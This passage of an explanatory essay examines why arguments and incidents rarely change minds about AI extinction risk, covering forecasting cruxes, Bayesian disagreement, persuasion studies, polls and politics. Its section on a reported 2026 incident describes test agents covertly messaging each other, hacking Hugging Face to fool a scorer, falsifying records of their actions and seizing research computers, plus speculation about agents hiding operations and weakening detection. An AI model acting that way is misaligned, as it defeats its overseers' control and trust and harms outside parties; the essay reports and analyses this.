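and the value of a question is their uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It will be 0.2575 if the event happens and 0.1888 if it doesn't, an average of 0.2128, so the question is worth about 0.0045. A crystal ball that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173. Her question is worth about 2 percent of that, which sounds feeble but would have put it among the best questions for the concerned group.

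Some questions have no value because the answer would not change a person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the public archive of the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of doom at 3 percent. She sees a 15 percent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate of doom will stay at 3 percent whether or not the attack happens. A question about a shocking event can also have very little value for someone who is almost sure the event won't occur. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast to 1.3 percent after two AI disasters with increasing death tolls, but gave such a sequence only a 0.25 percent chance by 2030.

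A second measure is whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. Imagine that Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent, but both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Their dispute about extinction comes from their dispute about growth, so they will agree in 2030, when they know whether the growth happened. The researchers hoped to find such questions.

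### The best cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues found no question whose answer would be likely to bring the two sides much closer. The best one was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer would narrow their disagreement. For the median pair, the gap was expected to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5 percent.

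The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of five of the events, followed by its median forecast of catastrophe in each case. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row don't have to average out as Alice's do.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
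| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Progress towards technology that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

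In the first row, a demonstration would make the median sceptic ten times as worried but would barely affect the concerned participants, many of whom already expect AI to develop such abilities. They would learn more from years of progress without one. In the second row, the concerned group would be greatly reassured if alignment researchers changed their minds, but the sceptics would not be swayed. People who investigate what worries them most may therefore learn a lot that won't persuade the other side.

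Several topics that newspapers often cover had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average more than 4 percent up to 2030, whether AI would write successful apps and publishable academic reviews by itself, and whether governments would require tests before a model's release. An optimist who proves that AI has raised growth, or a critic who mocks it for failing to, is probably arguing about something that neither side's view of extinction depends on.

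The 5 percent figure has limits. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far people would move if several surprising things happened together. The participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. When asked about an AI resisting being switched off, a worried person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a minor incident that only technically met the definition.

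Arithmetic also limits the sceptics. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. So a person who is confident that a danger is tiny will always report that few questions are likely to change their mind, and the method can't show whether that confidence is justified.

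### Closer over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, in which AI caused extinction, halved the population or made people report very low well-being. The median estimate was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the sceptics. Spread evenly, that 30 percent would be about 3.5 percent per century, far more than the 0.12 percent the sceptics gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The broader list of outcomes explains part of the difference, but the rest suggests that sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100.

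The sceptics don't expect advanced AI to come much later than the concerned group does, however. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

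Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens during those four centuries. Some sceptics argued that a system needs physical as well as mental abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks will still require people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's effects to lag far behind its abilities, though by decades rather than centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute says its explanation of what the sceptics expect in the meantime is only preliminary.

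Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so forecasts at that range express little more than attitude. But the answers show that "sceptic" was a misleading label. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die.

### Newcomers, experts and a debate audience

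All 22 participants had firm opinions before they started, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. People who haven't made up their minds may be easier to persuade. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes and answered questions and counterarguments for about 50 more. Among 89 people who filled in a questionnaire before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The median overstates the change, because the mean rose by only about 6 points and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

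People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their answers. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine became more worried and none less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, acknowledges that people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker. They also answered straight after hearing him, and nobody checked whether they still thought the same a month later.

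The result was different in a June 2023 debate, where Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Beforehand, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points to the opponents. That implies a final vote of 64 to 36, though another account gives 61 to 39. The voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people responded. A swing of 3 points could easily have come from a change in who voted. The result is better evidence that a debate can leave an audience's views roughly unchanged than that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments.

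Severin Field, whose survey found that experts tend to see AI either as a tool or as an agent, also asked them how well they knew the main ideas of safety research. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those familiar with it, 15 percent thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

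Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. That is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning methods, so a sceptic could say that fear comes from not knowing the engineering. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject without becoming much more worried.

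Field also randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, in styles from sober to dramatic, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned no such dangers. None had a clear effect. Only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect.

### Why the arguments moved so few people

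One possible explanation is that the two sides started from different priors, the probabilities people hold before considering the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same priors must have the same estimate once each knows the other's and both know that they know it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it looks doubtful here. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

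People who start with very different estimates can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should move someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, and someone who puts it at 25 percent to about 77 percent. Raising the median sceptic's estimate from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and eight weeks of conversation are unlikely to provide that.

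Priors also affect which outcome people think needs explaining. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default. The sceptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, while the concerned participants said that survival would require many separate things to go right.

The groups also had different standards of evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical reasoning and wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous, while the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory. Both standards are reasonable. Long arguments about the future have often been wrong, but anyone who waits for a demonstration is assuming that people will survive the first one. More debate can't easily settle this, because the groups disagree about how much to trust arguments in the first place.

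Trust also mattered. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether experts of its own kind would change their views by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is sensible: if people whose reasoning you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something important. But this also means an argument from outside the group may have little effect until insiders repeat it.

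The influence of self-interest and identity is harder to measure. In Field's survey, the average AI safety researcher disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, scoring 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the average person in industry leaned towards agreeing, at 3.57. Both groups' answers suited their careers. Their work may have shaped their opinions, or they may have chosen it because of them. Both sides also have reasons not to change their minds, since superforecasters have reputations to protect and people in industry have salaries. Some people reasonably suspect that the worried side has more to lose, because if it is right its members are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could raise a risk estimate from 0.1 to 3 percent without much embarrassment.

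The Forecasting Research Institute noticed possible personality differences between the two groups. The sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Each group had only eleven people, so these are just ideas for a future study.

The failure to convert anyone may also be ordinary. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their theories, but many better understood when each theory held. By that standard the study of AI risk did reasonably well, because the participants learned that they disagreed more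 about what would happen after AI became powerful than about whether it would become powerful. In their public letters of autumn 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander likewise made more progress on what AI can do than on whether it will seek power.

### Where argument does work

People can be persuaded by arguments they dislike. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed this in 2024 with more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the government was behind the September 11 attacks. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it to a language model, which responded to those points over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

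*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up, tested whether the chatbot had an advantage because people don't see it as belonging to a political side. The conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the chatbot persuaded people mainly through facts. The messenger may still matter in other disputes. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who thought their opponent in a debate was an AI moved towards its position more than people who thought they were facing a human. This was only a correlation, and people may have decided that their opponent was an AI after agreeing with it.

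The conspiracy experiments had two features that the dispute about AI lacks. The first is a body of settled facts. Someone who thinks that burning jet fuel couldn't have brought down the World Trade Center can learn that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts. There are no such facts about how a superintelligence behaves. People can correct each other about what present systems have done, but predicting what will happen by 2100 takes judgement, and the participants' skill at short forecasts helps only modestly. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

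*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance and much less randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. Suppose you know that at least one and at most four of its six sides have a star. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably say one in six. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might just as reasonably say four in six. In the same way, a sceptic may be reporting the danger that somebody has demonstrated, and a worried person the danger that nobody has ruled out, so they could argue for 80 hours without either finding an error in what the other had said.

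The second missing feature is a known correct answer. Costello and his colleagues could count a fall in belief as a success because the theories they chose were false. When a concerned participant goes from 25 to 20 percent, or a Harvard audience goes from 50 to 57, nobody yet knows whether the argument made their views more or less accurate. Even if a method reliably brought the two sides together, that might only be because one side was more persuasive.

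## Whether incidents change minds

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. The reactions over the following months are the best evidence so far on whether a real incident can persuade people whom arguments could not.

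### Early failures or no agreed alarm

A warning incident, often called a "warning shot", is a real but limited failure that people treat as evidence of worse to come. Rodney Brooks expects people to have time to correct course, and Joseph Carlsmith thinks this plausible. The Cuban missile crisis is a hopeful precedent. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962, and less than a year later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. By 2023 some people who feared AI were openly hoping that the next public scare would come from a system too weak to do much damage and would frighten people into preparing for stronger ones.

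Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, that no event would settle the matter. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

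Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm so as not to seem foolish, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because the signs will always be open to argument. Even inventors misread the signs in their own field. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Experts have also been too hopeful, as with fusion power, which equally supports Yudkowsky's point that people can't easily tell how close a technology is. His essay is mainly about whether people will recognise that human-level AI is near, but the argument applies just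 as well to accidents, since people can disagree about what an early accident means.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several of its models, with reduced safeguards, to see how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work on its own task, without contacting the others or using the internet.

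While looking for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve, agents found an unauthorised way to leave one another messages. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

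Most of these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Early reports suggested they were trying to steal the answers, but within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

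Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was a solution. Several volunteered for experiments that ended their own attempts but gave the group useful information. Agents also tested ways of falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications, aimed at the automatic scorer, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

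After the attack, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. This account contradicts Jesse Singal's claim that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, although Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and one OpenAI team had noticed, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't understand how serious this was. They repaired the system and restarted the tests.

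The outside investigation was limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted they were aware that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. We can therefore be more certain of how many agents and messages were involved in the incident than of why those agents acted as they did.

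### Proof of danger or a badly run test

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares the attack with the typical cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test to make it pass. By comparison, she writes, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

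Cotra fears that after another jump of this size, agents might try to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. Since they might hide it well, she isn't sure people will get another warning as clear as this one.

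Cotra's 50 percent is a feeling, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is or whether the remaining steps are harder than the ones already taken. The agents also left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could read them, which is far from running a secret operation. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to hide, but thinks they easily could have.

Jerry Kaplan, the entrepreneur who dismisses the risk of extinction, told Mounk that the incident showed "incompetence and negligence". He says that OpenAI disabled its models' safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He considers that reasonable in a test, but says the test environment then failed completely. He also objects to the image of a thousand criminals joining forces, because the agents were one program running many times. In his view, talk of a breakout distracts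 people from the company's responsibility for a badly designed test.

Good evidence supports part of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report at Hugging Face, the victim, also described the incident fairly mildly, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

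But negligence explains only why the agents could get out, not why they tried or why they carried on after noting that the attack might be unauthorised. Kaplan's point about a single program is a fair warning against treating 700 agents as 700 independent decisions, but it isn't very reassuring, because companies will go on running thousands of copies of the same model, and any fault in one will be in all of them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

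The incident can be both a badly run test and a sign of misaligned models. The larger dispute depends on which fault is harder to fix. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies could find out more by running the same tests in properly sealed environments and counting how often agents try to leave. The results would support Kaplan if attempts became rare once the impossible tasks were gone, and Cotra if they continued.

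### How one incident can widen the gap

Even people who agree about the strength of the evidence may end up further apart. Suppose Carol gives the danger case a 1 percent chance of being right and David gives it 30 percent. They agree that an attack like this one was twice as likely to have happened by now if the danger case is right (60 percent) as if it is wrong (30 percent).

Under Bayes' rule, both should double their odds. Carol's odds go from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 99, which is about 2 percent. David's go from 3 to 7 up to 6 to 7, about 46 percent. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 44. David may think Carol is ignoring a disaster, and she may think he is panicking.

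The table shows what would happen after more incidents, if each was twice as likely under the danger case and independent of the others.

| Incidents so far | Carol | David | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| One | 2% | 46% | 44 points |
| Four | 14% | 87% | 73 points |
| Eight | 72% | 99% | 27 points |

The gap grows until the fourth incident and becomes smaller than it was at the start only after the eighth. In practice this would probably take more than eight incidents, because several break-ins with the same cause don't count as separate evidence. Incidents can eventually reduce the disagreement between two reasonable people, but they may increase it for years first, and if David is right, people may not have that long.

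Real disputes are harder because people disagree about how strong the evidence is. If Carol shares Kaplan's view, she may think that careless tests lead to break-ins whether or not AI threatens humanity. She would then consider the attack equally likely either way and should stay at 1 percent. If David thinks the attack is five times as likely if AI does threaten humanity, he should go up to 68 percent.

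The rule also applies when nothing happens. On the original figures, if there had been no such attack by now, David should have lowered his estimate to about 20 percent. Anyone who would have kept the same estimate without an attack can't consistently raise it after one.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that, in the same month, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies supported a call to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and delayed training its most advanced systems while it strengthened its safeguards.

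The public reaction grew much stronger on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts had 173 million views by September 25. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI gained more prominence with the public in one week than in the whole previous year.

Coxon offered little new evidence. Prospect points out that people had been making the same claims for years, and suggests that his posts may have been what finally made a public already uneasy about AI react. He resigned seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack alone evidently didn't cause the surge. The attack may have made people more willing to believe him, but we can't test this because we can't observe how September would have gone without it.

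Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Many members of Congress asked for regulation. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Yet by the end of the month he had brought the leading companies to the White House to sign an accord promising to police themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Google restricted access to its new Gemini model over safety concerns.

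The journalist Robert Wright said on Shapira's programme that Trump was "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train". He expected the accord to have little substance and thought the investigation would have served its purpose by the election. An accord that leaves companies to police themselves is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind about the danger, and better evidence that he thought voters were worried.

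### The campaign against people who warn

Johnston, who criticises the industry's political influence, also studied the backlash. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine were already being used before Coxon resigned, but each became much more common straight afterwards.

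Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the industry supports. Johnston concludes that people connected to the industry were largely responsible for producing and spreading the attacks. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, and that some on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

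Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake took part in the attacks, but it is weaker on whether anyone coordinated them. He searched for accounts that were making these attacks, so he couldn't measure how common the attacks were in the wider debate. Attacks would also increase suddenly after a hugely popular post if thousands of annoyed people replied independently. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the danger of AI, but he didn't do the same count for them.

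The attacks may still have worked. Johnston thinks they were turning a question about regulation into one about party loyalty, and notes that the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". People who welcomed the idea of a public scare in 2023 had worried that the issue would become partisan. They pointed to climate change, where many Americans became more sceptical even as scientists came to agree.

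### The November elections

According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress in November, and voters' opposition to AI data centers helped decide important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centers. Others attacked the influence of technology billionaires. Voters can hold both complaints without having thought about whether AI could cause human extinction.

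Two networks of political funds fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which Marc Andreessen and other technology investors support, wants light rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

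Those totals favour Leading the Future because it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and combined the spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. The industries' side lost nine of the first twelve races called. In those twelve, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

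Leading the Future had its best-known success in June, before the attack, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. In November, Republicans lost all over the country, and many of the candidates who received industry money in competitive races were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Their defeats are therefore weak evidence that the attack turned voters against the industry.

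In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't distinguish voters worried about superintelligence from those who didn't want a noisy data center nearby.

### Polls before and after

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question in March and September 2026, so its results can show whether opinion changed. In March, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the attack and Coxon's resignation, 53 percent said so, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. The share who expected more good than harm was 34 percent both times.

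Other polls appear to show larger changes, but they compare answers to different questions.

| Topic | Before the attack | After the attack | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | 55% expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |
| Speed of development | 71% say too fast (Economist/YouGov, May) | 64% say too fast (AP-NORC, October) | No, different pollsters |
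| Human extinction | 27% call it likely (The Argument, May–June) | 33% see a high risk (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | No, different questions |

A reader who ignored the last column could argue from the second row that the attack had calmed people, or from the third that it had frightened them. The figures on speed come from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The October figure on extinction comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

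Quinnipiac's question also has a limit. It was about daily life, so people could become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their answers. In September, 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no matching figure from March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that some kinds of worry did grow.

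Public opinion of AI had been getting worse for years before the attack. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares answers to a Pew Research Center question. Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one by June 2026. YouGov had also found, well before the attack, that concern about AI ending the human race was higher than in March 2025. Even a clear rise in concern after July might therefore have been part of a longer trend.

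The public also seems to have drawn a different lesson than Cotra did. After a summer of news about agents acting on their own, Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33 percent worried more about the agents.

### Who changed their mind

Few if any prominent techno-optimists seem to have publicly accepted the danger case because of the attack. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, came closest in his actions when he backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future in September. But people withdraw money from political groups for many reasons, and doing so is not a statement about extinction. Steven Pinker admitted that AI was more capable and its makers more reckless than he had expected, but in November he still rejected most stories of doom.

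Other optimists changed their views less. Kaplan blamed the test. Tyler Cowen suggested that people who expected doom should be betting against the stock market. David Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast kept criticising Amodei, and Jensen Huang put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Prakash Narayanan said that he had expected much crazier things than the attack. It is reasonable not to change a forecast on those grounds, since people learn little from an event they fully expected. But optimists who use this reply should say what would have surprised them.

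The attack also fell short of the best crux in the 2023 study, which was whether testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The agents gained access and information, but the investigators didn't report that the agents had copied themselves or resisted when OpenAI stopped them.

The clearest changes came from people who were already worried. Cotra listed five things she had got wrong before she saw the evidence, including the number of agents and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. Paul Christiano had also become much more worried by September. Altman and Musk called for a slower pace, but both had talked about the danger for years, so they changed their policy more than their beliefs.

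### Preference cascades

The attack converted few people, yet many started speaking out. The economist Timur Kuran has an explanation that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People often hide an opinion when they fear losing a job or friends over it, and some need more support than others before they will speak. In a preference cascade, a few people speak, others then feel safe enough to join them, and each new group makes it safer for the next. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

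Imagine ten employees who all privately think that their company is developing AI too fast. The first will say so even if nobody else does. The second and third will each speak only after two others have, the fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first employee speaks and nobody follows. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person, she joins the first. That is enough for the third, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken. An outsider would see a very different company, although nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

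The idea resembles Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room, but it suggests he was partly wrong. As he predicted, people never agreed on what the attack meant. But one widely shared resignation made it easier for many people to act at the same time. By October, thezvi was describing a preference cascade "with continued strong momentum", citing another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. He thought opponents were attacking people connected with AI safety to stop the cascade. That would make sense under Kuran's theory, because the attacks make speaking out riskier.

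The cascade theory fits AI researchers fairly well. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was already 10 percent, so many of them had held this view long before the attack and reported it anonymously. The theory would be easier to test if someone had surveyed the same researchers again in autumn 2026. A large rise in their private estimates would point to persuasion. If the estimates had stayed the same while many more researchers spoke publicly, a cascade would be the likelier explanation.

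The theory fits the public less well, because ordinary Americans weren't hiding their fears. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of voters in a poll taken shortly before the attack thought AI would probably cause human extinction, yet only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. They told a pollster what they believed, but it mattered little to their politics. Coxon and the attack seem to have drawn attention to a belief people already held, rather than persuading them or giving them the courage to speak.

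If much of the movement in 2026 was a cascade, the number of people who spoke out is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was. A thousand people who sign a letter may have made up their minds years earlier. Cascades can also hide opinions. After the 1989 revolutions, people who had supported the old governments had good reason to keep quiet. Similarly, if warning about AI becomes the safe thing to do in a laboratory or a parliament, some people who doubt the danger may pretend to believe in it.

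## Choosing arguments and messengers for an audience

Changing people's minds is harder than getting them to say publicly what they already think, and how much a speaker can achieve depends on the audience.

A committed opponent will rarely convert, since even weeks of argument changed most participants' views very little in the expert studies. A more realistic goal is for both people to learn to state each other's case fairly and name an event that would change their own minds. An undecided listener may change their mind within an hour, but the change matters little unless it lasts and survives the other side's best reply.

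A policymaker doesn't have to share the speaker's beliefs to support the same policy. A senator who votes for independent audits because she fears hackers has helped someone who fears superintelligence. Politicians also want to know what voters will accept. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, voters preferred compulsory review of the most capable models before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one. A politician can learn from this that supporting compulsory review is fairly safe politically, but not whether the review would prevent a disaster.

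### Which messages people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would lead the public to demand AI regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times on average.

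Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it measures which ones they prefer, not how well each one works. If one message would persuade 60 percent of people to sign a petition and another 50 percent, the second could lose most comparisons and still be very effective. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore not be the best at getting people to act.

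Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

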